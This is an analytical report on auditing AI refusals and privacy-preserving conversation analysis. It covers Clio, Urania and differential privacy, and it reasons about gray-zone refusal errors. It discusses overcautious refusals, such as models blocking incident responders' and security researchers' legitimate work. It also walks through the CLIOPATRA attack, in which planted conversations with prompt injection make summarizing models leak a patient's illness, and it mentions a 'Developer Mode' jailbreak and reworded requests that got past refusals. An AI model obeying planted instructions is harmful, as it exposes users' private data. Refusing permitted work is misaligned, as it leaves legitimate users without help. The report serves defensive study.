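Here *pₖ* is the share of conversations in category *k*, and *K* is the number of categories. The result is 0 if every conversation falls into one category and 1 if they are spread evenly. Their question about how users engaged with Claude's output scored 0.80, and the one about productive friction scored 0.75.

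This check can identify a question that gets the same answer for nearly every conversation, but it does not measure accuracy. If 2% of conversations contained refusals, a yes-or-no question about refusal would score only 0.14 if Claude answered it perfectly, but about 1 if Claude answered by tossing a coin.

A better check would use an independent record. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify each session and compared the labels with automatic records of whether any code had changed. Code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labeled as creating or modifying code. This figure resembles precision, so it doesn't measure how many sessions with code changes the model put in other categories. METR likewise compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found a correlation.

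Such a record exists for refusals only where a safety classifier blocked the request. Anthropic could use that record to check Claude's answers about blocks without reading conversations. To check Claude's answers about its own refusals, people would have to read conversations, perhaps from users who had agreed to this.

### What Anthropic withheld

Before sharing the results, Anthropic edited or removed some of the open-ended clusters. Its appendix gives these figures:

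| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figure for clusters excludes the facet that Anthropic removed because of its wording. The second column does not measure misuse, because a cluster can contain conversations that don't fit its description.

Anthropic says it wants the public to know about misuse of Claude without helping people misuse it. It therefore shared most clusters that described violations of its rules and withheld only those that described how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why.

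The reason is a good one, since a clear description of a successful trick could serve as instructions. But when a user gets around a safeguard, Claude may well have answered a request it should have declined. Outsiders therefore probably see less of Claude's wrongful compliance than Anthropic does, though Anthropic does not put it that way. Its Safeguards team receives the aggregated data on violations that Anthropic Insights finds. No similar concern applies to over-refusals, because describing a harmless question that Claude declined gives an attacker little help.

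Anthropic could narrow the gap by publishing each withheld cluster's subject and size, and whether Claude complied, without describing the method. An outside group could then report, for example, that users had obtained attack code in several hundred conversations, though it still could not judge how serious the code was.

The Stanford paper describes the removals differently. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for violating its usage policies, and that their statistics cover the rest. If that were literally true, their data would lack most of the rule-breaking Anthropic detected, and any estimate of wrongful compliance would be far too low. On Anthropic's account, most of the detected rule-breaking is still in the data. The data include a cluster about pressuring Claude to drop its refusals, which fits Anthropic's account better, but an outside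 auditor would need to know which account is right before calculating a rate.

Outsiders can study workarounds freely in WildChat. One conversation that Shao and colleagues reproduce opens with a long message telling ChatGPT to imitate a "Developer Mode" that never refuses an order. Researchers can read the whole exchange and judge each reply. But the trick relies on ChatGPT treating 2021 as the end of its knowledge, so researchers can learn little from it about the methods that work on Claude in 2026.

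## Attacks on Clio's privacy and a version with a mathematical guarantee

Anthropic shares Clio's cluster descriptions with outsiders because it expects the system's four privacy layers to hide what any one person told Claude. *CLIOPATRA*, a paper by researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, reports that an attacker who plants conversations can get past all four layers in a copy of the system. Google has built a system similar to Clio, Urania, whose privacy relies on a mathematical proof instead of a model's judgment. The methods that protect its users also hide small groups of requests, which is a drawback for an audit of refusals.

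### How planted conversations got past the four layers

The researchers attacked a copy of Clio that they built from the published description, rather than Anthropic's own system. They filled it with 1,000 random WildChat conversations and added an invented medical one. In one example, a user says that their 47-year-old father, who has a history of lung cancer, has trouble breathing and swollen lymph nodes. The attacker tried to learn the illness. The researchers repeated the test with 100 such conversations.

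The attacker knew the patient's age and gender, one symptom, and a list of illnesses the patient might have. They also knew which models the copy used and how many conversations a cluster needed. They could open accounts and read the published descriptions, but they couldn't see anyone else's conversations. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker wrote a chat that mentioned the known details, so that the software would probably place it near the patient's conversation.
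2. In the same chat, the attacker included instructions aimed at the models that would later summarize it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
3. If a cluster needed 50 conversations, the attacker planted 49 copies. The cluster could then appear only if another conversation joined it.
4. The attacker searched the published descriptions for the known details and read off the illness.

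If no description matched, the attacker could decline to guess. The results depended heavily on which company's models ran the copy:

| Models | Patients whose illness the attacker named | Share named correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 65 of 100 | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20 of 100 | 100% |
| Gemma | 19 of 100 | 100% |
| Claude | 17 of 100 | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% therefore comes from Qwen, a family of models for which nobody had designed Clio's instructions. The figure for Claude is the more relevant one, and it is still serious. A model that guessed every patient's illness from the known details alone was right for only 22 of the 100 and could not tell which guesses to trust. With Clio's output, the attacker named fewer illnesses but could be confident in them. (With 17 correct answers out of 17, the true precision could still be as low as 84%.)

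The attack became much less effective as the collection grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Claude models ran the copy, the attacker named an illness for 26 patients when the collection held 1,000 other chats, eight when it held 10,000 and two when it held 100,000. Both answers at 100,000 were correct, but two cases are too few to estimate how often such answers are right. Anthropic's outside researchers worked with samples of about 250,000 chats, where the attacker might name an illness even less often.

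All four layers depended on something the attacker could influence or on a model that made mistakes. Claude Haiku 3, which wrote the conversation summaries, left the illness in 49 of 100 summaries despite instructions to remove personal details. The minimum cluster size did not help, because the attacker supplied nearly all the conversations it required. The model that wrote the cluster descriptions then followed the planted instructions.

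Across the four families of models, the attacker confidently extracted an illness from 163 clusters, and the model doing the final check rejected none of them. It gave more than half a perfect privacy score because the descriptions had no names and age and gender are common information. That reasoning is sound for a reader who has nobody in mind, but it fails against an attacker who already knows the patient and only needs to learn the illness.

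The researchers also tried the attack on programming conversations, which are closer to the system administrator's conversation. The attacker knew the company's name and the type of app, and extracted a secret access key in 56 of 100 cases. But the invented users asked for the key to appear exactly as written, so the test was probably easier than attacking an ordinary programming chat.

### Anthropic's threat model and the Imperial College audit

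Anthropic has published a threat model that describes the attackers and harms it wants to guard against when it shares data with outside researchers. The harms include linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about that person, and disclosing information about small groups and organizations. Revealing a known patient's illness would clearly be a violation by this standard.

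The threat model assumes a competent outsider who has the published clusters, any information the public could reasonably find, and the most capable AI models available. Anthropic gave this document and the clusters from its outside-research pilot to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks to try to identify users, with $1,000 in Claude credits and an offer of more.

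The lab did not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic does not consider this a violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to run the same linking test on future releases.

This is useful evidence that the published clusters are hard to trace to individuals. It doesn't address the attack in *CLIOPATRA*, though, because the lab received clusters from a study that had already finished, so it couldn't plant anything.

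Anthropic considered planted conversations separately and called the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what the study was about. The planted conversations would then have to be picked in the random sample, form a cluster, and get past the automated check and the staff who read every description.

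*CLIOPATRA* argues that the pilot weakens the first of these obstacles, because an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance and plant conversations to match. Anthropic's threat model includes malicious researchers only as people who might design a harmful study, and it assumes that those who plant conversations are uninformed outsiders. The paper also cites Anthropic's threat reporting as evidence that malicious actors already have very large numbers of conversations with Claude.

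Staff review may do little to stop the attack either. In another version, the planted instructions made the cluster description look like a harmless request on a different subject while still including the illness. When Claude models ran the copy, the attacker named the illness of 25 patients, compared with 26 for the undisguised version.

Random sampling is a much better defense. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to send about 49,000 planted chats to get about 49 into the sample. A patient who had discussed the illness in one conversation would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, and planting more chats wouldn't raise it. For a patient with 100 such conversations, the chance would be about 10%. Anthropic is therefore probably right that an attack on a chosen person would usually fail, but the protection comes mainly from sampling,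 and heavy users get less of it.

The researchers reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. The researchers doubt these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

Planted conversations could also distort an audit of refusals. Suppose a sample has 200 questions about a published web server flaw, and Claude refused 10 of them, or 5%. If someone adds 50 requests that Claude is certain to refuse, the rate rises to 60 out of 250, or 24%. This takes less luck than using planted conversations to learn a user's illness, because the attacker doesn't need any particular user to be in the sample. Anthropic regards such manipulation as a threat to the research rather than to privacy, and considers it impractical for the same reasons as the privacy attack.

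### Leaks without an attacker

A badly designed summary can reveal private details even without an attacker planting anything. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with 3,000 artificial conversations, many of which contained a made-up email address, phone number or other traceable string. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and described each one by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained these strings, 50 had at least one in their published description.

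Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to remove anything that looked like an identifier. No planted strings remained, but this was almost guaranteed because the software had patterns for those kinds of strings. It would not recognize a description such as "the only vet in the village". Clio is also designed to produce general descriptions instead of quotations, so the test shows a risk of quoting users but doesn't estimate how often Clio leaks private information.

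The clusters lost to the minimum size are more relevant to an audit. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32, a drop of 41%. The lost clusters had held only about 7% of the planted strings, so they must have been small. A similar rule applied to real traffic could remove a large share of the rarer subjects while leaving most conversations in the results.

### What differential privacy guarantees

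Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can affect what a company publishes. It compares two collections, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. Let *M* be a procedure that turns a collection into published results, using some random noise. *M* satisfies (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results,

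Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *E*] + *δ*

The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. If *δ* is zero, no result can be more than e^*ε* times as likely with the administrator's conversation in the collection as without it. A small positive *δ*, such as one in 100,000, allows a slight departure from that limit.

A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the administrator's conversation is in the collection. When *δ* is zero, the published results can raise that estimate to at most 51% if *ε* is 0.04, 73% if it is 1, and 99.3% if it is 5. These limits hold whatever else the attacker knows, even if the attacker wrote every other conversation in the collection.

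Clio lacks that last property. But the mathematical guarantee covers only what the company publishes. The company still holds the conversations, and its staff may be able to read them.

### How Urania produces its summaries

*Urania*, presented in 2025, applies this guarantee to a process much like Clio's:

1. A model summarizes each conversation, and software converts the summary into an embedding.
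2. A private version of k-means chooses the cluster centers, with enough noise that no single conversation can move them much. Software then assigns each conversation to the nearest center.
3. Software adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. A model picks at most five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
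5. A model writes each cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step isn't given any conversations, so instructions planted in a chat cannot reach it. An access key can't appear in a description because it is not on the keyword list. The list must not reveal anything private, so the researchers built it from public conversations or with a differentially private method.

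The privacy losses from these steps add up because an attacker can combine their results. Suppose the administrator's conversation makes the published centers up to e² times as likely and, given those centers, the published sizes up to e¹ times as likely. Together, both can be up to e² × e¹ = e³ times as likely, so the total *ε* is 3. Keyword counts add their own *ε* in the same way.

Counting keywords in 1,000 clusters causes no more privacy loss than counting them in one, because each conversation is in only one cluster. Writing the descriptions adds no privacy loss, because the model uses only results that are already private. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, call this second rule post-processing and the adding up of privacy losses composition.

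The guarantee covers one conversation, but a user may have many. If the administrator asked about her server in ten conversations, an *ε* of 1 for each would add up to 10, loosening the bound to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Urania's size threshold also counts only conversations, whereas Clio requires a minimum number of accounts too. One very active person could therefore meet Urania's threshold alone, although the cluster's description would still contain only general keywords.

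*CLIOPATRA* tests its attack against Urania. When Claude models ran both systems, the attacker's precision fell from 100% against the copy of Clio to 65% with *ε* at 50 and 48% with *ε* at 25, because noise sometimes put the wrong illness in a description. The noise helped even though these settings are so weak that the formal guarantee means almost nothing. But with Qwen models and *ε* at 50, precision was still 100%. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both papers.

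### How much detail Urania loses

To measure the loss of quality, Urania's researchers built a simplified version of Clio without formal privacy and ran both systems on a public set of chatbot conversations. They checked what share of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's. Each total for *ε* below is the sum of the values for the clusters, their sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list.

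| Total *ε* | Topics covered |
|---|---:|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Urania missed 9% of the topics even without noise, but the noise caused most of the loss. As *ε* fell from 17 to 5, the number of clusters dropped from about 3,700 to 300. The private k-means found fewer usable centers and placed many centers far from any conversations. The researchers call a total *ε* of 5 "high privacy", although it still lets one conversation make a result up to 148 times as likely.

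The first reduction, from a total of 17 to 14, is the most worrying for an auditor because topic coverage fell by 36% while Urania lost only 11% of its clusters. *Urania* suggests that the private clustering may systematically leave out certain kinds of conversation, but the researchers could not tell which ones.

Knop and Liu point out that language models preferred the private summaries in up to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the summaries are good, because both systems averaged below 1.4 when a model scored each summary separately from 1 to 5. Some private summaries were plainly worse. For a conversation about whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio produced "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania produced "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

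The researchers also tested whether an attacker could tell if a sensitive conversation was in a collection of 100. The attacker scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only 200 runs, chance could easily explain a difference that small. The case for Urania's privacy rests on its proof, and *CLIOPATRA* is much better evidence than this test that Clio's approach can fail.

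### Private counts of fixed categories

More recent work relies less on clusters and more on questions chosen in advance. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They asked 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to remove an object, and published privacy-protected totals. They also dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

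The total *ε* for the study was at most 0.04, far below the settings in the 2025 tests. Random sampling can help achieve this, because an attacker cannot be sure that a given conversation was in the sample at all. If each conversation has a probability *q* of selection and the analysis of the sample has a cost of *ε*, the overall cost is

log(1 + *q* × (e^*ε* − 1))

With a 1% chance of selection, an *ε* of 1.6 on the sample becomes about 0.04 overall, so a developer with a lot of traffic can offer strong privacy and still get useful counts.

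A question about whether the assistant declined would fit this design. But Tucker-Ray and colleagues measured what users asked for, not what Gemini gave them, so their study can't show how well the method would record refusals. They also say they couldn't read the conversations to check the model's answers about them. A very precise private total could therefore still be wrong, because the noise in the count is known exactly but the model's mistakes are not.

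*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, September 2026) does not use clusters. The researcher first writes a list of concepts without looking at the private records. Software then gives each record one unit of weight, divides it among a few of the concepts, adds up the weights for each concept, adds noise to the totals, and releases the ten largest as a "semantic plan". A language model writes a summary from the plan, and another program rejects any claim that the plan does not support.

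This method can protect all of a user's records together. Software adds them up and, if the total exceeds a fixed limit, scales it down to that limit. In Razeghi's tests, someone who had written 40 reviews could count no more than someone who had written one. In an audit, the administrator's twenty refused conversations would likewise count no more than one, so the results would be closer to a count of affected users than of refusals.

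Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and on reviews of beauty products and restaurants, but not on chatbot conversations. A language model rated the method's summaries as more faithful to their data than those from a system modeled on Urania, but it rated only three summaries per method on each dataset. Simple private counts of existing categories did at least as well.

Rare concepts were still easy to miss. When Razeghi added a few invented records about a new concept, the concept seldom ranked among the ten largest, though it did so more often as the number of records grew. An audit could miss mistaken refusals on an unusual subject in the same way. Publishing the noisy totals for every concept would avoid this, but the auditor would still miss any problem that nobody had thought to include as a concept.

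*SHIP* (October 2026) organizes private results into a hierarchy. To test a report's quality, it breaks the report into separate statements, then measures what share of them the data support and what share of the true statements the report contains. An auditor would learn more from these measures than from a model's preference between two summaries.

Google has also worked on keeping conversations private from its own staff. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system for studying AI features that run on people's devices. In slides about the system, Tandon (2026) states that neither the analyst nor the system's operator can see the data, and gives an *ε* of 1 for each user when the system looks for new labels. In an audit, such a system would limit both staff access to conversations and what outsiders could learn from the published results.

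### What the guarantee would cost an audit of refusals

A hypothetical sample has 150 conversations about installing web server patches and 20 in which people ask how attackers exploit a newly published flaw. Claude refused six of the first group and 12 of the second. An auditor uses Urania with an *ε* of 1 for cluster sizes and a threshold of 50, the minimum that Tucker-Ray and colleagues used.

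Urania takes its noise from a distribution in which a value of *x* has probability

(1 − e^−*ε*) ÷ (1 + e^−*ε*) × e^(−*ε*|*x*|)

With *ε* at 1, the noise is zero 46% of the time and between −3 and 3 about 97% of the time.

| | Installing patches | Exploiting a new flaw |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations | 150 | 20 |
| Refusals | 6 (4%) | 12 (60%) |
| Size after noise, 97% of the time | 147 to 153 | 17 to 23 |
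| Published with a threshold of 50 | Yes | No |

The noise barely changes the larger cluster. The smaller one would appear only if noise added at least 30 conversations to its count, and the chance of that is less than one in ten trillion. The auditor would therefore see the subject Claude usually helped with and miss the one it usually refused.

The 20 conversations might not form their own cluster, since strong privacy settings leave fewer cluster centers. If the software grouped them with the patching questions, the combined refusal rate would be only 18 out of 170, or about 11%.

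Lowering the threshold to 10 would bring back the small cluster, but its description would be unreliable. One conversation can add to five keyword counts, so each count gets only a fifth of the *ε* for keywords. If that *ε* is also 1, the noise in each count is typically about 7. With 200 keywords on the list, about two that appear in none of the 20 conversations would get a count of 20 or more, so the description could easily mention cooking or travel when no conversation did. In the larger cluster, a keyword that appears in 100 conversations would still stand out from the noise.

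Keywords also leave out the reason for a refusal. The administrator's conversation might have the keywords "web server", "vulnerability" and "cybersecurity" whether Claude answered or refused. The auditor could add "refusal" to the keyword list in advance without weakening privacy. But if "refusal" and "exploit" each appeared in 40 of 150 conversations, the auditor could not tell from the counts whether they were the same 40. The auditor also could not tell whether Claude refused because a user wanted finished attack code or because it misread a defensive question.

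An auditor could keep those facts together by using a fixed question, such as whether Claude declined to explain a published flaw to someone who had not asked for attack code. The answer would be a single private count, so the auditor would not have to reconstruct the refusal from separate keywords. But as with Razeghi's list of concepts, the auditor would need to suspect the problem in advance.

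A larger sample would help with either method, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of conversations. In a sample ten times as large, the 20 questions about the flaw would become about 200, well above the threshold. But the analysis would cost about ten times as much to run, and a larger sample would not help if users had asked only 20 such questions in total.

Revising the questions also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the privacy loss adds up across every set of results that auditors see from the same conversations. Ten runs with an *ε* of 1 would bring the total *ε* to 10. Auditors could avoid most of that loss by testing the wording on WildChat first, although such testing was not fully reliable in Anthropic's pilot.

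## What conversation records cannot show about a gray-zone decision

Even if auditors could read every chat, they would often be unable to tell whether a refusal was right, because that depends on who the user was and what happened afterwards.

Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant how attackers exploit a newly published web server flaw, and 100 of them mean harm. The assistant refuses 2,000 people and answers the rest, so the records show a refusal rate of 20%. Two very different outcomes fit that rate:

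| | Refusals ignore intent | Refusals include every malicious user |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legitimate users refused | 1,980 | 1,900 |
| Malicious users refused | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate users helped | 7,920 | 8,000 |
| Malicious users helped | 80 | 0 |
| Refusal rate in the records | 20% | 20% |

If everyone asked in much the same words, the assistant would need luck or information beyond the question, such as a verified identity, to refuse every malicious user.

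If only 100 users are malicious, at least 1,900 of the 2,000 refusals must fall on legitimate users. An auditor who somehow knew that malicious users were this rare could therefore estimate fairly well how many legitimate users were refused. But the number of malicious users who got help could still be anything from 0 to 100.

### The break-even rule

Refusing a legitimate user may still be the right policy if the danger is great enough. With *p* again as the malicious share, *H* as the added harm of an answer and *B* as its benefit to a legitimate user, an assistant that can't tell the two groups apart should refuse everyone only if

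*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

With *p* at 1%, *H* must be more than 99 times *B*.

Refusing 20% of people at random is never the best policy. If *H* is more than 99 times *B*, the assistant should refuse all 10,000 people, and if *H* is less than that, it should answer them all.

Refusals are easier to justify if they include every malicious user. Compared with answering everyone, they stop 100 malicious users but also turn away 1,900 legitimate ones, so they do more good than harm if *H* is more than 19 times *B*. If *H* were 50 times *B*, these refusals would be worthwhile and random ones would do more harm than good, but the records would show a 20% refusal rate in both cases.

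*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 19 models separate risky requests from harmless ones. Its 141 prompts about protein design came in matched sets of three, which gave the same task for a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use protein. Each model's score was its refusal rate on the dual-use prompts minus its refusal rate on the harmless ones. By a similar calculation, the random refusals in the table would score 0, and the refusals that include every malicious user would score 0.81.

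Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate, so a model's refusal rate was a poor guide to how well it told the prompts apart. Weidener and colleagues could calculate the score because they had assigned each prompt a risk level. A developer has no such labels for its users' intentions. Even the labels in the study describe the protein rather than the person asking, who might be a vaccine researcher.

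### Why chats do not reveal *p*, *H* or *B*

The malicious share, *p*, is hard to estimate because attackers and defenders ask the same questions. Campbell and colleagues give the example "how does this persistence mechanism work?" A persistence mechanism is a way of keeping access to a hacked computer, so the answer is needed both by criminals trying to stay in and by defenders trying to remove them.

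Criminals can give the same explanation of their purpose as honest users. In the defense competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorization, but only 13.7% of the same requests with those words removed. The 2024 models may have treated claims of permission as a sign of trickery. An auditor would also struggle to interpret such a claim, because it is good evidence of honesty only if honest users make it more often than dishonest ones.

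Investigations of abuse give only a minimum for *p*, since they count only the attackers who were caught. This uncertainty matters because if *p* is ten times smaller, the break-even value of *H* is about ten times larger.

The added harm, *H*, depends on what a person manages to do with the answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, but it did find signs of help on individual steps. It could have missed a real effect because so many people in both groups failed to finish, and newer models may help more. An auditor reading the chats might have expected a large benefit, because a clear protocol looks useful even if the user can't carry it out.

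The benefit, *B*, is just as hard to see. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its security team asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyze the attackers' commands and code. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that the models largely refused. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's complaint that models like Opus and Fable "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

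Anthropic's records might contain the refused requests, but they would not show how much time the team lost or that another model did the work. Because the team could use that other model, Claude's answer would have been worth less than the full value of the investigation. Attackers have substitutes too, which lowers *H*. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer's blog post, points out that criminals can use downloadable models with the refusals removed.

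### People disagree about which refusals are wrong

Human judges would sometimes disagree even if they knew all three quantities, and they sometimes disagree about whether a reply is a refusal at all. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three people's labels for replies to XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Their labels differed on about 11% of the replies, including ambiguous partial answers.

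People disagree about how harmful a request is. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range, where many gray-zone requests would probably fall. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, while men and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

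The raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation by themselves, compared with 27% for the content of the requests. A different panel would therefore probably rank the requests similarly, but it could still decide the close ones differently.

Even experts can disagree about whether a reply was appropriate. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had mental-health experts rate AI replies on a five-point scale. One expert gave 170 replies a 4 on keeping appropriate boundaries, and another gave 163 of the same replies a 2. Averaging those scores would produce a 3, a rating neither expert gave.

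Developers also seem to disagree, judging by how their models behave. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on 61 biology tasks adapted from published research, and the refusal rate ranged from 7% to 74%. They conclude that developers have no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety, and that such a test has "no single correct answer."

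People may find it easier to agree on general rules than on particular requests. *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made changes where they did not. But two people who agree that a model should help defenders and refuse criminals can still disagree about a particular request.

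An audit can report this disagreement as a range. Suppose three security specialists review 200 refusals. All three call 110 wrong and 40 right, and they split on the other 50. A majority vote would give a single error rate, but a range of 55% to 80% would show how much the rate depends on the standard used.

### What users do after a refusal

A person whose request was refused in the records may still have gotten an answer. *RAW* classified what users wrote after a refusal in conversations from 2023 to 2025 that contained some sign of risk. Of the follow-up messages with text, 58% repeated or reworded the request. Another 20% tried to get around the refusal with tactics such as role-play or manipulation, which appeared in 6.5% of follow-ups after an answer.

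In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 41% of the follow-ups were empty messages, which prompted the model to try again. In a spot check, the model often then supplied what it had just refused.

Retrying makes random refusals even less useful. If the assistant in the 10,000-person example refused 20% of attempts at random and everyone it refused tried twice more, only about one of the 100 malicious users would be left without an answer. If malicious users are more persistent than administrators, most of the people left without an answer will be administrators.

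Rewording a request does not prove bad intent, because professionals do it too. TechTarget reports that a team at the security company ExtraHop asked AI agents to investigate a flaw in Windows, and many refused when the request named the flaw. Most completed the task when the team described the problem as a server making unexpected connections. An auditor who saw only the second version might classify it as ordinary network troubleshooting and never connect it with the refusal.

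Other users leave after a refusal. *RAW* estimated this effect for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The effect also depended on who was using the model. For the same version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample selected for risky requests. The users of these public chat services were often enthusiasts and testers, so the figures may not apply to ordinary customers.

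Some professionals avoid the stricter models. Krell, of the company Suzu Labs, told SC Media in July 2026 that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. When users like him avoid a model, its refusal rate can fall even though the model is as strict as before. Suppose security professionals send 5,000 of 100,000 requests, and the model refuses 20% of theirs but only 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall refusal rate is 1.19%. If the professionals then send 3,000 of their requests to another model instead, the rate falls to 0.61%.

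Complaints in the chats are a poor substitute for the missing requests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that people tend to give feedback on unsatisfactory answers rather than on refusals. In *RAW*, complaints were eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer, but most users who wrote again simply retried. People who expect a refusal may never ask, so an auditor would have no record of what they wanted.

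### Accounts missing from the records

Clio's published results, OpenAI's replays and the Anthropic Insights pilot each left out business accounts or software built on the models, which many professional researchers use. This could bias an audit in either direction, because business users may differ from other users in their intentions and needs.

Suppose 2% of consumers who ask about the web server flaw mean harm, but only 0.1% of business users do. The assistant should refuse all the consumers if *H* is more than 49 times *B*, but it should refuse all the business users only if *H* is more than 999 times *B*. If *H* were 200 times *B*, it should refuse the consumers and answer the business users. An auditor looking at consumer accounts could correctly approve the refusals, and a developer could then wrongly conclude that the assistant should refuse business users too.

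A refusal can also be more disruptive in business software. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated research task can stop the whole task. If a model refused 2% of steps at random, it would interrupt about a third of all 20-step tasks, but an auditor who counted replies would find only a 2% refusal rate.

### What the records do show

Auditors can identify some mistakes without knowing anyone's intentions. When a model refuses one request and answers a nearly identical one, as in the matched pairs from *RAW*, at least one decision was wrong by the break-even rule, unless the users' accounts differed in some relevant way. The largest sets of conversations contained hundreds of such pairs.

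Unusually high refusal rates on particular topics can also help identify over-refusals, especially when the topic itself suggests a harmless purpose. In the competition data from Campbell and colleagues, models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (making a computer harder to attack) but none of the requests for help with reading logs. If a developer found a similar difference in its own traffic, the hardening requests would be a sensible place to look for over-refusals, because an answer about hardening usually adds little harm.

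Comparing models can also reveal mistakes if each model gets the same requests, as in a replay. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions at separating dual-use prompts from harmless ones, and was no better at catching the dual-use ones. It must therefore have refused more harmless prompts or fewer dual-use ones, and neither is an improvement.

### Appeals and verified access

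A developer can learn something from appeals about the people it refused. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* is a form for users who believe its cybersecurity safeguards have blocked legitimate work. Successful applicants get looser safeguards, so a reviewer judges the applicant's work in general and not only the blocked request.

It would be hard to calculate an error rate from the results. If 50 of the 2,000 refused users in the example appealed and 45 proved they were legitimate, the 90% success rate would apply only to people who chose to appeal and would be weak evidence about the other 1,950. Anthropic could learn more by inviting a random 200 of the refused users to have their cases reviewed. If 110 of them proved they were legitimate, at least 55% of the refusals in the sample affected legitimate users. The true share could be much higher, because legitimate users might ignore the invitation.

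Developers already collect similar evidence when they verify professionals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported plans to extend OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI says approved defenders get fewer refusals from its classifiers. It could count how many of these people it had refused before verifying them, which would give a minimum number of legitimate users refused.

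Anthropic reorganized its own program in October 2026 into three levels of access, and individuals can apply only for the "Defense" level. Anthropic may reject an organization because of the organization's legal environment or because it mainly serves military or police customers. A rejected applicant is therefore not necessarily malicious, so auditors should not use rejections to estimate *p*.

Many legitimate users never apply for verification. Safeguards stopped techtipsy's author from using Claude Code to fix a security flaw that the tool had found in the author's own product. The author objected to the wait, to handing over an identity document and to losing any exemption from data retention. Anthropic now allows some organizations with such an exemption to join, but people with confidential code may still stay away. Verified users are therefore likely to be more patient and less worried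 about privacy than professionals who gave up after a refusal.

Verification also changes the decision itself. If vetting reduced *p* from 1% to 0.01%, refusing everyone would be right only if *H* were more than 9,999 times *B*. In Marshall and colleagues' benchmark, 149 of the 542 prompts are ones that a model should refuse for the public but may answer for verified biologists. If a biologist gets an answer after verification, the earlier refusal withheld help from a legitimate user, though that does not prove it was wrong. A developer could measure the effect of the refusal by asking what the biologist did in the meantime.

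### Interviews with refused users

An interviewer could ask the system administrator whether she found the answer elsewhere, how long that took and whether her server stayed exposed. With her permission, the interviewer could also read the chat and ask what she had left out. Such interviews would provide direct evidence about *B* and about whether people reword their requests, switch models or stop asking.

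The developer should choose interviewees at random from everyone it refused, including those who left. Public complaints like techtipsy's are useful for finding problems, but they come from people annoyed enough to write. The developer should also interview some professionals who don't use its models, because they may have given up before the period the records cover.

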